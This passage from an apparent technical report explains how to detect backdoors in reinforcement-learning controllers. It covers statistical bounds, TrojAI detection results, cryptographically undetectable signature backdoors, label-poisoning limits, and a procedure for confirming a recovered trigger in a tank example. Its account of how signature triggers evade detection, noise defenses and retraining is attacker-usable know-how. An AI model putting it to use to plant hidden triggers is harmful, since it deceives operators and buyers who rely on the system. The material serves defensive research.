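The upper bounds given earlier for the false-alarm rates of *BIRD* and *PolicyCleanse* come from one formula. If a method raises no false alarms on n clean controllers, the bound at the 95% level is the rate q at which that result would have a 5% chance:

$$(1-q)^n = 0.05, \qquad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Clean controllers tested, no false alarms | Upper bound on false-alarm rate | Possible false alarms per real backdoor |
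|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 45 |
| 50 | 5.8% | 6 |
| 299 | 1.0% | 1 |

The last column assumes that one controller in 100 has a backdoor and that the method finds all of them. The bound also applies only to controllers like those tested.

### Reinforcement learning in TrojAI

TrojAI ran a series of competitions, called rounds, in which the organizers tested teams' detectors on clean and backdoored models that the teams had not seen. Reese and colleagues give average AUCs for three rounds with reinforcement-learning policies. AUC is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen backdoored policy as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one.

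| Round | Trigger | Detectors | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized LavaWorld | A cross of five lava squares | 19 | 0.989 |
| Colorful Memory | A pattern of wall colors | 17 | 0.947 |
| Safety Gymnasium | Other objects flanking or following the robot | 8 | 0.950 |

These averages leave out submissions that missed a performance threshold, so they show what the better detectors achieved.

Safety Gymnasium is the closest to a physical controller because its states and actions are continuous. A wheeled robot uses distance readings to drive to a green target and avoid a red obstacle, while other objects move at random. When those objects move in a fixed formation around the robot, the backdoored policy drives towards the obstacle. Detectors were correct on 84.5% of the policies with a success rate of at least 98.5% and on 93.9% of the others, so they were less accurate on the high-performing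 policies that a buyer is most likely to choose.

Trigger inversion doesn't seem to be the reason for the high detection scores on LavaWorld. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the program as a whole, and their trigger-inversion table lists an AUC of 1.00 on both LavaWorld rounds. But the only reinforcement-learning method described in that chapter doesn't explicitly invert triggers. It measures how the policy's action scores and value estimate respond to small changes in clean observations, and feeds those slopes to a classifier trained on known clean and backdoored agents. Statistics of the network's weights, computed without any inputs, also reached AUCs of 0.99 and 0.95 on the two rounds.

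The program therefore provides good evidence that a detector can recognize backdoored policies, but not that anyone can recover their triggers. The slope and weight methods also need many labeled policies for the same or a similar task. A vendor that produces hundreds of controllers could build such a collection, but the buyer of a single controller usually can't.

A high AUC also doesn't determine where to set the threshold for judging a single policy. If the scores of clean and backdoored policies follow bell curves of equal width and the AUC is 0.95, a threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate catches only half of the backdoored policies. Qiu and colleagues encountered this kind of problem with MNTD, another classifier trained on clean and backdoored networks, which had a good AUC but wasn't suitable for judging a single model.

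### Provably undetectable backdoors

Some backdoors are impossible to find efficiently, at least under standard cryptographic assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two such results for classifiers in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

In one result, an attacker can take any classifier and add a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The key lets the attacker change the classifier's answer by slightly altering any input. For a defender who can query the model but not inspect it, finding even one input on which the backdoored and original classifiers differ is computationally infeasible without the key. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help someone without the key create new ones.

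The other result holds even when the defender has the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's random numbers. No efficient algorithm can distinguish the resulting backdoored model from a clean one. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model, those built on random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random ReLU units. It assumes that certain lattice problems, or the planted clique problem, are hard.

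Neither proof covers a multilayer policy trained by reinforcement learning. An attacker could presumably attach a signature check to a controller as well, but the query-only result does not guarantee that the check would stay hidden from someone who reads the weights.

A defender with a simulator can find a trigger by random simulation if it occurs often enough in ordinary operation. Goldwasser and colleagues note that undetectability requires backdoored inputs to have a vanishingly small probability under the normal data. The tank's trigger region occurs once in about 1,900 states, so random simulation can find it and the undetectability theorems don't protect the attacker. Random simulation would practically never find a signature trigger, because it would have to produce a valid signature by chance.

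Controllers with few sensors, however, have little room for a signature. Suppose the tank's four sensors report 12 bits each and the attacker may alter only the last four bits of each reading. A defender can then try all 65,536 combinations of those 16 bits from a single starting state. Secure signatures need far more bits, but there is plenty of room for them when a policy reads camera images or a long history.

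Goldwasser and colleagues also suggest adding random noise to each input before it reaches the model, a defense that doesn't require detection. This works if the defender knows how far a trigger can move the input. In the tank, noise smaller than the sensors' own error would scramble a signature hidden in the last few bits. But an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare for it, and noise that small would do nothing against a trigger region 0.2 standard deviations wide. Further training may not help either, because signature backdoors can survive gradient updates.

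Kaneko showed in October 2026 that this kind of cryptographic protection is impossible if the attacker plants the backdoor only through the labels of poisoned training data. The proof uses the fact that a training procedure that installs the trigger condition from m labeled examples has also learned that condition. A defender with m labeled examples of their own can therefore run the same procedure and query the resulting model to test whether a new input is a trigger. This test is as accurate as the attacker's backdoor. The result doesn't contradict the earlier theorems, because the attackers in those theorems tamper with the random numbers or the model itself.

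The result also doesn't carry over directly to reinforcement learning. Its proof requires training inputs drawn independently from one fixed distribution, but a policy's actions affect which states it visits. More importantly, a defender checking a new controller has no labeled examples of the trigger, and Kaneko acknowledges that access to the weights doesn't supply them.

After an incident, an operator may have some labeled examples. If the trigger is a box over the tank's four readings, then by a standard result in learning theory, about 410 independent labeled examples are enough for a 95% chance of recovering it with at most 10% error. The examples have to come from a mixture of triggered and ordinary states. A ten-minute flood would add 600 steps to the log, but many would be nearly identical, so together they would be worth far fewer than 600 independent examples.

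### Confirming a recovered trigger

A defender with a simulator can check a recovered trigger in five steps.

1. Replay it from states that the search never used, with new random disturbances, and run each state again without the trigger. If it works from all of 100 independently chosen states, its true success rate is at least 97% at the 95% level. Keep a record of the states where it fails, because a planted trigger may work only when the water is high.

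2. Apply it to clean reference controllers, then run the whole search on each of them. If the references fail in the same way, the likely cause is ordinary sensor dependence or a difficult task. A failure that appears only in the suspect is more suspicious, especially if it involves a reading that the task hardly needs.

3. Trace the edges of the region, starting from a point that activates the behavior. In the overlap example, a random point in the recovered box has a one in four chance of doing so, and 11 points give a 95% chance of at least one success. Changing the inflow in both directions from there until the outlet reopens gives the true edges, −1.1 and −0.9. Repeat this from several points in case the region has gaps.

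4. Check whether the state is physically reachable. Start from normal operation and vary only what an attacker could control, such as the inflow. If the simulator reaches the state, see whether the policy's action is harmful when the readings are true. If it can't, list the sensors that an attacker would have to falsify, and keep the candidate as a possible sensor attack.

5. Repeat the search with new random seeds, and again after any repair. Exclude the regions already found, because one policy can contain several backdoors. Compare the traced regions, since two searches may return different points from the same one. Agreement between searches isn't enough to confirm a backdoor, because they can all return the same false trigger.
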